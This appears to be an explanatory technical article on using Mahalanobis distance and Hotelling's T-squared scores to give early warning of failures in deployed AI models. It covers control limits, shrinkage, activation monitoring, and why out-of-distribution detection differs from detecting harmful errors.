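# Statistical distance scores as early warnings of failure in deployed AI models

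## What a deviation score measures and what counts as a warning

A deviation score is a number that measures how far an observation lies from data that an operator treats as normal. The observation usually consists of many measurements taken together, such as the temperatures and pressures in a chemical reactor or the numbers a neural network computes while processing a prompt. The best-known deviation score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis introduced in 1936 to compare skulls. Harold Hotelling had published a closely related test statistic, T-squared, in 1931, and engineers now use it to monitor industrial processes for faults.

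Both need only examples of normal operation, so an operator can compute them without having seen the system fail or having a theory of how it fails. This is useful for deployed AI models because nobody can list in advance all the ways they may go wrong. The drawback is that the score measures only difference from past data. That difference may not accompany failure, or may appear too late for anyone to act, and this may well vary from one system to the next.

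### Distance from the reference data

Suppose an operator records p measurements on each of m normal cases. These cases are the reference data. Their averages, one for each variable, form the mean vector μ. The covariance matrix Σ is a table with p rows and p columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each variable (the square of its standard deviation), and the other entries hold the covariances, which show how strongly two variables rise and fall together. For a new observation x the squared Mahalanobis distance is

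D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The difference x − μ is a column of p numbers, and ᵀ turns that column into a row. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, corresponds to dividing by the variance when there is only one variable. In that case the formula reduces to ((x − μ)/σ)², the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. For several uncorrelated variables it is the sum of those squares, so the matrix is needed only when variables are correlated.

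Take two variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so that a case high on one is nearly always high on the other. Compare the points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). In both, each variable sits 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, which is unremarkable: about 13% of the values of a normally distributed variable lie at least that far out. For this covariance matrix the formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 1.8 x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

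The point (1.5, 1.5) scores 0.45/0.19, or 2.4, and the point (1.5, −1.5) scores 8.55/0.19, or 45. If the two variables are jointly Gaussian, 99% of normal cases score below 9.2, so the first point is ordinary and the second is extremely unusual. A check of either variable alone would pass both points.

The two points score differently because the reference data have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal where the two variables agree, but only 0.1 along the diagonal where they disagree. Both points lie at a squared straight-line distance of 4.5 from the mean, and the score divides that 4.5 by 1.9 for (1.5, 1.5) and by 0.1 for (1.5, −1.5). The Mahalanobis distance is the straight-line distance after rescaling the data to have the same variance in every direction. The score is therefore most sensitive to movement in directions where the reference data varied least, regardless of what those directions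 mean.

The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives an example using production data from 20 groups of four items, with two positively correlated measurements of each item. Separate charts for the two measurements show no signal. The joint score exceeds the limit for two groups because their measurements depart from the usual relation.

Checking each variable separately also produces more false alarms. A limit at three standard deviations gives a false signal on one normal variable 0.27% of the time. According to the chapter, the chance of at least one false signal among p independent variables is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^p, which is 24% for 100 variables and 93% for 1,000. An operator can reduce false alarms by widening the limits, but when variables are correlated, this makes separate charts even less likely to catch a point like (1.5, −1.5).

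### Hotelling's T-squared and its control limit

For one new observation, Hotelling's T-squared is the squared Mahalanobis distance with the estimated mean and covariance in place of the true ones. For a batch of n observations with average x̄, it is

T² = n (x̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x̄ − μ).

The factor n is needed because averages vary less than single observations. In the two-variable example, a single case at (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.26, well below the limit of 9.2, but a batch of 40 with that average scores 10.5 and crosses it. Batch averages therefore reveal small, lasting shifts, but they can hide isolated cases. A single case at (1.5, −1.5) scores 45 by itself, yet a batch of 40 that includes it scores only 1.1 if the other 39 average zero. The operator also has to wait for the batch to fill, though charts that accumulate evidence from one observation to the next can shorten the wait. An operator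 worried about a gradual change in a model's users would want the batch average, while one worried about a single dangerous answer would want the score of each case.

The control limit is the value above which the score raises an alarm. If the operator knows the true mean and covariance and the data are jointly normal, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, and the limit is a percentile of it. The 9.2 above is the 99th percentile for p = 2. In practice the operator estimates both quantities from m reference cases, and the errors in those estimates push the scores of new normal cases upwards. The limit for a single new observation then becomes

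limit = [p (m + 1)(m − 1) / (m (m − p))] × F,

where F is the value that a variable with the F distribution, with p and m − p degrees of freedom, exceeds with the chosen false alarm probability. Yu and Sun (2012), in *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, give an equivalent formula. As m grows, the limit approaches the chi-squared one. How fast it does so depends on the number of variables, as the 99% limits for a few cases show:

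| Variables (p) | Reference cases (m) | F-based limit | Chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 195 | 76 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 81 | 76 |

With 50 variables and 100 reference cases, a normal new observation scores about 104 on average. An operator who used the chi-squared limit of 76 would raise an alarm on most normal cases.

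All of these limits assume normally distributed data. Batch averages tend towards a normal distribution even when single cases do not, so the batch version is somewhat robust to non-normal data. *Lurking Variable Detection via Dimensional Analysis* (del Rosario, Lee and Iaccarino, 2017) relies on this kind of robustness when it uses T² to test for variables missing from a physical experiment. (Its version estimates the covariance from the batch itself, so the batch must contain more observations than variables. A monitoring chart takes the covariance from earlier reference data.) Limits for single observations lack this robustness. The simplest remedy is to score a fresh set of cases from normal operation and place the limit at, say, the 99th percentile of those scores. This requires many such cases but no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

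Statisticians divide the work into two phases. In Phase I the operator examines historical data, removes abnormal cases and estimates the mean and covariance from the rest. In Phase II the operator scores new observations against those fixed estimates. The two phases need different limits because each Phase I case helped determine the mean and covariance it is scored against. With m single observations, no Phase I score can exceed (m − 1)²/m, or about 18 for m = 20, however abnormal the case. The correct limit for these scores comes from a beta distribution. Phase I can take several rounds. In the production example, after the operator removed the two abnormal groups and recomputed the limit, a third group exceeded it, which left 17 of the 20 groups as the standard for later monitoring.

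Every later alarm depends on what the operator accepts as normal in Phase I. *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T² Statistic*, by Williams, Woodall and colleagues, describes earlier research on historical data in which the process shifts partway through and stays shifted. The shift inflates the usual covariance estimate, so if it occurs near the middle of the data, the chance of a signal falls below the false alarm rate and keeps falling as the shift grows. Estimating the covariance from differences between consecutive observations largely fixes this, because a lasting shift affects only one of those differences, but this estimator is poor at finding isolated outliers. The paper also cites a finding that trends, cycles and correlation over time can produce extremely large T² values in a process that has no fault. Logs from an AI service are likely to contain all of these, including a weekly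 traffic cycle, so an operator should not expect the textbook false alarm rate to hold.

### What to measure in a neural network

A reactor's sensors determine what x contains, but with a neural network the operator has to choose what to measure. The operator can record features of the input (the brightness of an image, the length of a prompt), the activations (the numbers the network computes internally while processing the input), or statistics of the output, such as the probability the network assigns to its chosen answer.

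Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2022), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, argue for monitoring activations from a hidden layer. Raw inputs have too many dimensions for a change in their distribution to stand out, and the output often carries too little information. At a late hidden layer, the network has discarded much irrelevant detail but has not yet reduced the case to a label. Their monitor compares each new case with a reference sample for the class that the network predicts. It needs correct labels only for the reference data, which suits a deployed model because true labels for new cases tend to arrive late or never.

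An alarm from such a monitor has two possible causes. The network may have misclassified a familiar kind of case, which then differs from typical members of the class it was assigned to. Or the case may come from a distribution that the training data did not cover. The score does not distinguish between these causes, and only misclassification is certainly a failure.

Malinovskaya and colleagues also do not use the normal-theory limits, because the distribution of the activations is unknown and they consider it too restrictive to train a network so that its activations follow a prescribed one. They instead rank cases by data depth, a measure of how central a point is within the reference sample. One of the four depth measures they compare is a function of the Mahalanobis distance, so they still use that score, but without the F-based limit.

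Language models require further choices because they compute a vector of activations at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). A 1,000-token response from a model with 32 layers yields 32,000 vectors. The operator has to pick a layer and decide whether to score the last token of the prompt, each token of the response as it appears, or an average over the whole response. This decision also affects how early a warning can come. The operator can score the prompt before the model writes anything, but can average over the response only once it is complete, which is too late to stop it.

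### Too few reference cases, and shrinkage

The formula for D² requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, and that inverse does not exist when there are too few reference cases. After their mean is subtracted, m cases can vary in at most m − 1 independent directions. The estimated variance in every other direction is zero, and the score would have to divide by it. For example, a layer with 4,096 activations has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a reference set of 1,000 prompts leaves at least 3,097 directions with zero estimated variance. With slightly more cases than variables, the division is possible but unreliable. The smallest variances are estimated much too low, so normal cases receive enormous scores, as in the table row with 50 variables and 100 cases.

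Shrinkage is the usual repair. The operator replaces the estimated covariance S with a compromise,

S(λ) = (1 − λ) S + λ v I,

where v is the average variance of the variables, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least λv, so the inverse exists for any λ above zero.

Shrinkage steadies the score, but it does so by reducing sensitivity in the directions where the score was most sensitive. In the two-variable example, setting λ = 0.1 lowers the correlation from 0.9 to 0.81 and raises the variance along the direction of disagreement from 0.1 to 0.19. The point (1.5, 1.5) still scores about 2.5, but the score of (1.5, −1.5) falls from 45 to 24. At λ = 1 all correlation is gone and both points score 4.5. Shrinkage also invalidates the F-based limit, so the operator has to set the limit from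 the scores of fresh normal cases.

Alternatively, the operator can reduce the number of variables first. Yu and Sun compute T² on a small number of combinations of the original variables and use a second statistic, the squared prediction error, to cover what those combinations leave out. The second statistic is necessary because an observation can look normal on the retained combinations but lie far from the data in a direction that the reduction discarded. Yu and Sun choose combinations related to a measure of product quality, so a high T² indicates a kind of departure that tends to affect quality. This relates the score more closely to failure, but it requires quality records, and much of the appeal of a deviation score is that it does not need them.

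### Degradation models and remaining life

To predict when a machine will fail, engineers usually use a degradation model, which describes how a system wears towards failure. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods. Some models come from physics, such as equations for the growth of a crack or the chemistry of an ageing battery. These equations become impractical for complex machines with many interacting parts, so engineers instead use a health indicator, a single quantity that sums up the state of wear and is either measured directly or learned from several sensors.

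A useful health indicator must meet three conditions that a deviation score need not. It should move in only one direction, because wear is irreversible. Engineers can enforce this during training with a penalty that sums all steps in the wrong direction. The indicator should also track usage, such as charge cycles or revolutions, and reach about the same value at failure in every unit. When these conditions hold, engineers can extrapolate the indicator to estimate remaining useful life. If a battery loses one percentage point of capacity every 50 cycles and counts as failed at 80%, then a battery at 90% has about 500 cycles left.

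A deviation score of 45 cannot be used to calculate the time left before failure. It shows that an observation is far outside the reference data, but not how fast the system is degrading or at what score it will fail. The next observation may score 2. An engineer can turn the score into a health indicator if it climbs steadily in units that later fail and reaches a similar level in each by the time of failure. Establishing this requires records of past failures, and an engineer who has used them this way has built a degradation model.

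AI models probably do not degrade in this sense, because their weights stay fixed between updates. Their inputs do change, but a hostile prompt arrives all at once. Fink and colleagues list circumstances in which the assumption of steady degradation fails even for machines, including random external shocks, changes of operating regime and resets after maintenance. An AI service faces equivalents of each. Slow drift in the user population is perhaps most similar to wear, and a trend in batch averages might support a forecast in that case. For a single bad response, a deviation score can at best warn that it is coming, without estimating when.

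### Four tasks that share the name of monitoring

Much confusion about early warning comes from treating four different tasks as one. Consider a bank's customer assistant built on a language model.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that differ from the reference data. For example, if the reference data contain no Icelandic, a customer's message in Icelandic is out-of-distribution, even though the assistant may answer it well. Deviation scores are designed to detect such inputs, as are several other kinds of OOD detector.

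On another day the assistant starts repeating the same sentence and will continue until it reaches its length limit. An alarm raised after the repetition starts is detection of a failure already under way, and it can save only the rest of the response.

Suppose instead that the activations change 200 tokens before the first repetition and a monitor detects the change. This is a warning before onset, the moment the failure begins. Only this kind of warning gives the operator time to stop or redirect the response while it is still sound.

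Finally, the assistant tells a customer, in fluent, ordinary language, that a fee does not apply when it does. Deciding that this answer is wrong or harmful means judging the result against a standard of correctness. The answer may not be statistically unusual in any way.

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for language models, separating a verdict on the finished response, detection once the failure has begun, and warning before it begins. Their scheme omits flagging unusual inputs, a task that doesn't involve failure. They argue that a test of early warning needs both an annotated onset of failure and an alarm threshold that the experimenter sets beforehand at the error rate intended for actual use, and that most evaluations lack at least one of these.

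When a deviation score raises an alarm on the prompt, the alarm always comes before any failure in the response, so its value as a warning depends on whether it picks out the prompts that lead to failure. Some failures also have no onset within a single case, as when an image classifier mislabels an X-ray in one step. Lead time can then be measured only over a stream of cases, for instance when a score on incoming images rises some weeks before accuracy falls.

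### Measuring how well an alarm works

Suppose three failures receive scores of 12, 7 and 3, and four harmless cases receive 5, 4, 2 and 1.

Recall is the share of failures that raise an alarm. With the control limit at 4.5, the failures at 12 and 7 raise an alarm and the failure at 3 does not, so recall is two thirds. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. Only one of the four harmless cases does, the one at 5, so the rate is 25%. Lowering the limit to 2.5 increases recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 50%. Judging a limit requires both figures and the volume of traffic, because a false positive rate of 1% on 100,000 harmless requests a day means 1,000 false alarms a day.

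AUROC summarises performance over all possible limits. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The example has three failures and four harmless cases, which make twelve pairs. The failures at 12 and 7 each outscore all four harmless cases and the failure at 3 outscores two of them, so AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. The meaning of an AUROC depends on which cases count as positive. In most OOD experiments the positives are unusual inputs, so an AUROC of 0.95 is evidence that the score detects unusual inputs, but it doesn't show how well the score would detect failures.

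Lead time is the interval from the first alarm to the onset of the failure. If a response starts to loop at token 900 and the first alarm comes at token 750, the lead time is 150 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, that is three seconds, which is long enough for an automatic stop but too short for a human supervisor to act. If the first alarm comes at token 1,000, the lead time is −100 tokens and the alarm counts as a detection rather than a warning. De Negri and colleagues subtract the other way round, so a negative lead time in their results means the alarm came before the failure.

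AUROC takes no account of lead time, so somebody who chose a monitor by AUROC could easily end up with one that mostly fires late. De Negri and colleagues studied responses that fall into endless repetition, using linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. Unlike deviation scores, these probes are trained detectors, but the same measurement problem applies to both. Every looping response runs to the length limit, so a rule that fires only on the last permitted token reaches an almost perfect AUROC but can never give a warning. For one type of probe on one model, AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, yet the share of the 256 tokens before onset that the probe flagged was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. Across 27 probes, the ranking by AUROC on validation data agreed only weakly with the ranking by that share on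 test data (a rank correlation of 0.33, where 1 is full agreement).

Counting early alarms can overstate how well a monitor predicts failure. When failures tend to begin late in a response, even an alarm at a random moment will often precede them. De Negri and colleagues therefore compare each monitor with random alarms set to the same false positive rate, and count only its improvement over them. A deviation score needs this comparison at least as much, because it may stay high throughout an unusual conversation and so be high before any failure in it.

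Testing a monitor at several distances from the failure gives a fuller picture than testing it at one. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) does this for language model training runs, some of which collapse partway through. Each monitor receives data from a stretch covering 10% of the run that ends 2%, 5% or 10% before the failure point. Some runs fail too early to include the stretch at longer distances, so the number of failures tested falls from 100 to 97 to 86, and the results at long distances describe a somewhat different set of failures. In the part of the study where monitors can raise alarms, the threshold allows one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Language models given the full context of a run caught between 22% and 36% of the failures. An alarm that ignored the data and went off in one run out of five would catch up to 20%.

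## Why a rare input need not be a harmful one

A deviation score can warn of failure only if cases that end in failure tend to score higher than cases that do not. The formula for D² uses only the measurements x and the reference data, not whether the model's answer is correct or what happens to somebody who relies on it. Failures may well score higher in a particular system, but an operator has to test that system to find out.

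Suppose the bank in the earlier example introduces a card fee on 1 March. One customer asks the bank's assistant about card fees on 28 February, another asks in exactly the same words on 1 March, and the assistant tells both that there is no fee. If the prompt and the reply are identical, so are the activations and the score. No control limit can separate the correct first answer from the wrong second one, because x includes neither the date nor the bank's current fees.

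### Rare or common, harmful or harmless

Rarity and harm can combine in four ways. Here is an example of each for a car's traffic-sign classifier:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | A clean stop sign in daylight, which the classifier reads correctly | An ordinary 30 sign, which the classifier reads as 80 |
| **Rare** | A stop sign half covered in snow, which the classifier still reads correctly | An unusual sign that the classifier never learned |

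*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that a model may fail to learn a sign that appears in only a few training images.

A deviation score can at best separate rare inputs from common ones (the rows of this table), but a warning of failure has to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones (the columns). An alarm on every rare input would reject the snowy stop sign and accept the misread speed limit sign. How much this matters depends on how many inputs are rare but harmless, or common but harmful. If there were hardly any of either, rarity would predict harm very well.

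The same distinction applies to changes in a stream of cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a sensible warning has to respond to harmful shifts but not to benign ones, which leave the model's performance about the same. They therefore test whether a measure of performance, such as accuracy, has become significantly worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines a shift as harmful if performance falls too far below its level under normal conditions. The obvious way to measure performance requires correct labels, but a deviation score does not. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, argue that traditional shift detectors cannot distinguish harmful shifts from benign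 ones, so they extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's method to unlabelled data.

### A perfect detector of unusual inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish between inputs that differ from the training data and inputs that the model gets wrong. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and argue that a safety monitor should reject any input outside it. Two networks trained on the same images make different mistakes and so have different scopes, but whether an image is out-of-distribution depends only on the task and the training data.

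They also consider the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs ambiguous. In one example, a network classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, at increasing levels of brightness. Accuracy is 93.7% on the original images and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. It is hard to say at which factor the images become OOD. A detector that rejected everything at factor 2 would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one. The network still classifies one cat correctly at factor 4, but it labels an unaltered frog as a ship.

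Guérin and colleagues then examined how well a perfect OOD detector would catch errors. They used classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and a dataset of house numbers. They paired each dataset with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets showed classes absent from the classifier's training data, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar images, and three contained images with small alterations designed to cause errors (adversarial attacks). Using two network architectures gave 54 scenarios. Because the researchers knew where every image came from, they could simulate a detector that flagged all the OOD images and no others.

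For unseen classes, the median recall of errors was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. Recall was lower for the altered images and the attacks. Precision, the share of alarms that coincided with an error, was 1 for unseen classes, because a classifier is always wrong about a class it has no label for. Precision was considerably lower for the other kinds of OOD image, because the networks classified many of them correctly.

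A recall of 0.93 probably makes the detector look better than it is, because unseen classes made up a large part of those test sets. Suppose instead that 1,000 out of 100,000 images show unseen classes, and that the classifier is 93.7% accurate on the other 99,000. It then makes 1,000 errors on unseen classes and about 6,200 on familiar images. The perfect OOD detector catches only the 1,000, or 14% of all errors.

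Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including one that uses the Mahalanobis distance, and found that their ranking depended on the task. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training activations and flags anything outside them, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) reports that OOD methods were poorly suited to failure detection, the task of separating wrong predictions from correct ones, in its experiments. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several other studies that reached the same conclusion. The choice of test images can hide this problem. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises tests in which failures come only from shifts that change the correct label, as a new class does, because shifts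 that leave the label unchanged also cause failures.

One remedy is to exclude inputs that the model gets wrong from the reference data. The network in the brightness example misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and Guérin and colleagues argue that such images should not be used to define what is normal. When they left misclassified images out, the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision stayed at 0.68. The gain is small, but the change takes almost no extra work when the reference data already have labels.

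### Unusual inputs with ordinary activations

Real detectors are also far from perfect at identifying out-of-distribution inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these detectors measure the wrong thing. A feature-based detector, such as one that uses the Mahalanobis distance, measures whether an input produces atypical activations, not whether it comes from another distribution. The two can differ because a classifier learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart.

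The paper's simplest test used a small network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The network was then given photographs of dogs. It had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, and its activations for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The test measures detection of unusual inputs, not of harm, but the two coincide here because the network has no label for dogs and so misclassifies every one that passes the monitor.

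Li and colleagues then tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with three sets of OOD images. To estimate the error that no detector could avoid, they trained a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and OOD images, an advantage no operator would have in practice. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder sets, and they call its shortfall from an AUROC of 1 irreducible. The shortfall shrank only slowly in larger models, and was still above 5 percentage points on a difficult set for a very large network trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" may be too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But a score fitted only to familiar images is based on much less information than either classifier.

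The rest of the error came largely from irrelevant activations. Li and colleagues recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using between 32 and 256 combinations of the activations, and picked the number that worked best for each OOD set. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but they needed the OOD images to make this choice. The combinations that helped most with one set made detection worse on the others, so an operator who does not know what kind of unusual input to expect cannot choose them in advance.

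In another experiment, which bears on shrinkage, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix for one of the networks with the identity matrix. At each step, the resulting distribution fitted the familiar images less well, but AUROC for detecting OOD images improved. The directions in which the reference data vary least were evidently the wrong ones to emphasise for these images.

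### How extra variables dilute a shift

A short calculation shows why irrelevant variables do so much damage. It assumes, for illustration, that the reference data are normally distributed, that the operator knows their true mean and covariance, and that a group of cases has shifted by 4 standard deviations in one direction. It also assumes that the shifted cases have the same spread as the unshifted ones, because the average score depends on spread as well as position.

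With p variables, a normal case scores p on average, because each direction contributes an average of 1. The shift adds 4² = 16, however many variables there are. With 2 variables, the shifted cases therefore average 18, well above the 99% limit of 9.2. With 100 variables they average 116, which is below the limit of about 136. The limit is so much higher because it has to allow for random variation in the other 99 directions.

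| Variables (p) | 99% limit | Average score after the shift | Shifted cases that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 17 | 92% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 18 | 87% |
| 100 | 136 | 116 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1,107 | 1,016 | 2.5% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, an operator who knew which direction to watch would catch 92% of the shifted cases, but one who had 1,000 variables and didn't know the direction would catch only 2.5%. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the shift would have to be nearly 15 standard deviations before the average score reached the limit.

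If the shift lasts, scoring the average of a batch recovers much of the lost sensitivity. With 100 variables, four cases with the same shift raise the average batch score by 64, to 164, while a single case raises the average score by only 16.

### When distance does go with failure

The case for deviation scores is that models learn from data, so they should be less reliable where they had little of it. Linear regression shows this exactly. Suppose an outcome really is a linear function of some variables plus noise with variance σ², and that an analyst fits the function to m cases. The expected squared error of the prediction for a new case is then

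σ² (1 + 1/m + D²/(m − 1)),

where D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the new case from the m cases. With m = 50, the expected squared error is 1.06σ² for a case with D² = 2 and 1.94σ² for one with D² = 45. With m = 1,000 the figures are 1.00σ² and 1.05σ². So even in a model where distance is certain to increase error, the increase may be too small to matter once there is plenty of data. If the true relation stops being linear beyond the data, errors there can be far larger, but this formula cannot predict them.

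Neural networks have no such formula, but experiments suggest the same relationship. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, measured how atypical an input is by fitting a Gaussian to each class in a network's last hidden layer, with the same covariance for all classes. Their measure equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, plus a constant. Accuracy fell steadily from the most typical group of inputs to the least typical. Among inputs to which a network gave similar confidence (the probability it assigned to its chosen answer), the atypical ones were still more often wrong, so the distance provided information that the confidence did not. They found a similar pattern for a language model when they measured atypicality by how improbable the prompt was. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*,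 also found that a classifier's errors tend to occur where its activations have low probability.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem, but it concerns overconfidence, not error rates. It applies to logistic regression (a simple two-class model) on Gaussian data, where the fitted model has the correct form and the true effects of the variables are small. They prove that confidence exceeds accuracy by a wider margin as inputs get farther from the mean, and that this gap is larger with fewer training cases. In this model, inputs far from the mean also tend to lie farther from the boundary between the two classes, so the classifier is right more often on them. The evidence that models err more often on distant inputs therefore comes from the experiments.

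These results make it reasonable to expect some correlation between distance and failure in many systems. How strong it is depends on several conditions.

Using a distance score as a warning assumes that failures come from a shortage of data, but some have other causes. Ambiguity causes errors on quite typical inputs, such as a picture that could be labelled either a hog or a comic book, an example given by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. A language model that writes a convincing scam email on request does harm because it is good at writing emails. More training data of the same kind would make that failure worse, and there is no particular reason for the request to look unusual.

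The measurements must also capture what makes the input different, which the activations for dogs failed to do. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) formalizes this problem for a model that predicts how a controlled system will respond to a command, where the OOD score depends on the model's own prediction. The less the model responds to an unfamiliar command, the larger its error and the smaller the rise in the score. Suppose the prediction for a familiar command is exact, and moving a distance d from that command changes the true outcome by at least m × d but the predicted outcome by at most L × d, with L smaller than m. The error is then at least (m − L) × d, while the score rises by at most K × L × d, where K bounds how much the score can change per unit change in the prediction. With m = 1, L = 0.1 and K = 1, a command 5 units away produces an error of at least 4.5 and raises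 the score by at most 0.5.

Finally, the score's usefulness depends on where the harmful cases lie. The odds that a case is harmful depend on the ratio p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless), the density of harmful cases at x divided by that of harmless ones. When nearly all reference cases are harmless and normally distributed, D² measures how small the denominator is but not how large the numerator is. This matters little if harmful cases are scattered widely in all directions, but if they cluster, the ranking can be badly wrong. Li and colleagues give a one-variable example in which familiar values are normal around 0 and OOD values normal around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the OOD values are the harmful ones. A value of −3 scores 9 and a value of 2 scores 4, so the score ranks −3 as the greater concern, even though the density ratio is 0.0003 at −3 and 7.4 at 2.

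Distance and confidence carry different information, so an operator can use both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if one score indicates that the input is familiar and another indicates that the answer is correct. Using both scores made classifiers more reliable than using one. The familiarity score helped noticeably when the unusual images were very different from the training images, but little when they were similar.

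### When harmful cases are very rare

Even a score that correlates well with harm can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a score has a recall of 50% at a false positive rate of 1%. It raises an alarm on 50 harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 200 is genuine. Yet if the scores of harmful and harmless conversations both follow normal distributions with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.95, which is good by the usual standard.

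At two minutes each, a human reviewer would need about 335 hours to go through the alarms, which would include only half of the harmful conversations. Still, that is fifty times as many as a random sample of the same size, which would contain only one. The score could therefore be useful for deciding which conversations receive a more thorough check, but it would be a bad basis for blocking conversations automatically.

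The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.005%, or one harmless conversation in 20,000, for half the alarms to be genuine at the same recall. An operator who sets the control limit from the scores of normal cases would need several times 20,000 such cases to estimate it. False alarms would also affect some users more than others. If the reference data contain no Swahili, a customer who writes in Swahili might set off an alarm with every message.

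## Image experiments comparing Mahalanobis scores with other detectors

Image classifiers make it fairly easy to test whether failures score higher than successes. Image datasets come with correct labels, so researchers can check every prediction, and they can take unusual inputs from another dataset. Most experiments measure only how well a score separates these images from familiar ones. Fewer measure how well it separates the classifier's errors from its correct answers, and the Mahalanobis distance usually does worse on that task.

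### The Mahalanobis distance and its rivals

A Mahalanobis distance computed from a network's activations is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, so it is useful to compare it with other OOD detectors, which use different information about the same input. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, distinguish detectors that use a network's output layer, those that use its hidden activations, and those that run separately from the network.

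The simplest alternative to a Mahalanobis score is the classifier's output confidence. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The detector raises an alarm when the largest probability is low. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over all classes, so it also reflects the overall size of the logits. For example, the logits (10, 0, 0) and (2, −8, −8) give identical probabilities, with 0.9999 for the first class. Their energy scores are 10 and 2, so the second input is rated less familiar.

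A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from a new case's activations to the k-th closest reference case. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the operator has to store the reference cases and search them for every input.

Density models estimate how probable an input is. Reconstruction models learn to compress and rebuild normal images, so an image they rebuild badly counts as unusual. Both require a second model alongside the classifier.

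An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. If they disagree about an input, their average confidence is low. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running one network many times with random units switched off. Both methods require several computations per image.

Some detectors combine these ideas. ViM (virtual-logit matching), which is competitive with Mahalanobis scores in the comparisons below, uses both the logits and the length of the part of the activation vector that lies outside the reference data's main directions of variation.

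### A detector built from class means

Most image studies use a version of the Mahalanobis distance that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced for trained classifiers. The detector first runs every training image through the network and records the activations f(x) in the layer before the logits. It averages them class by class, which gives a mean μ_c for each class c. It then subtracts from each image's activations the mean of that image's class, and computes a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences together. For a new image, it calculates the squared distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

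score(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Each class needs its own mean because the classes form separate clusters. Suppose one activation is centred at −5 for one class and 5 for another, the two classes are equally common, and the variance within each is 1. A value of 0 equals the overall mean, so an ordinary Mahalanobis distance would give it a score of 0, even though no familiar image has a value near 0. The distance from the closer class mean gives it a score of 25.

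The shared covariance matrix is partly a response to limited data. A class with 500 training images and 512 activations cannot supply an invertible matrix of its own. There is also a theoretical reason. If the activations in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance, and the classes are equally common, then the class probabilities are a softmax of the logits

μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ f − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c.

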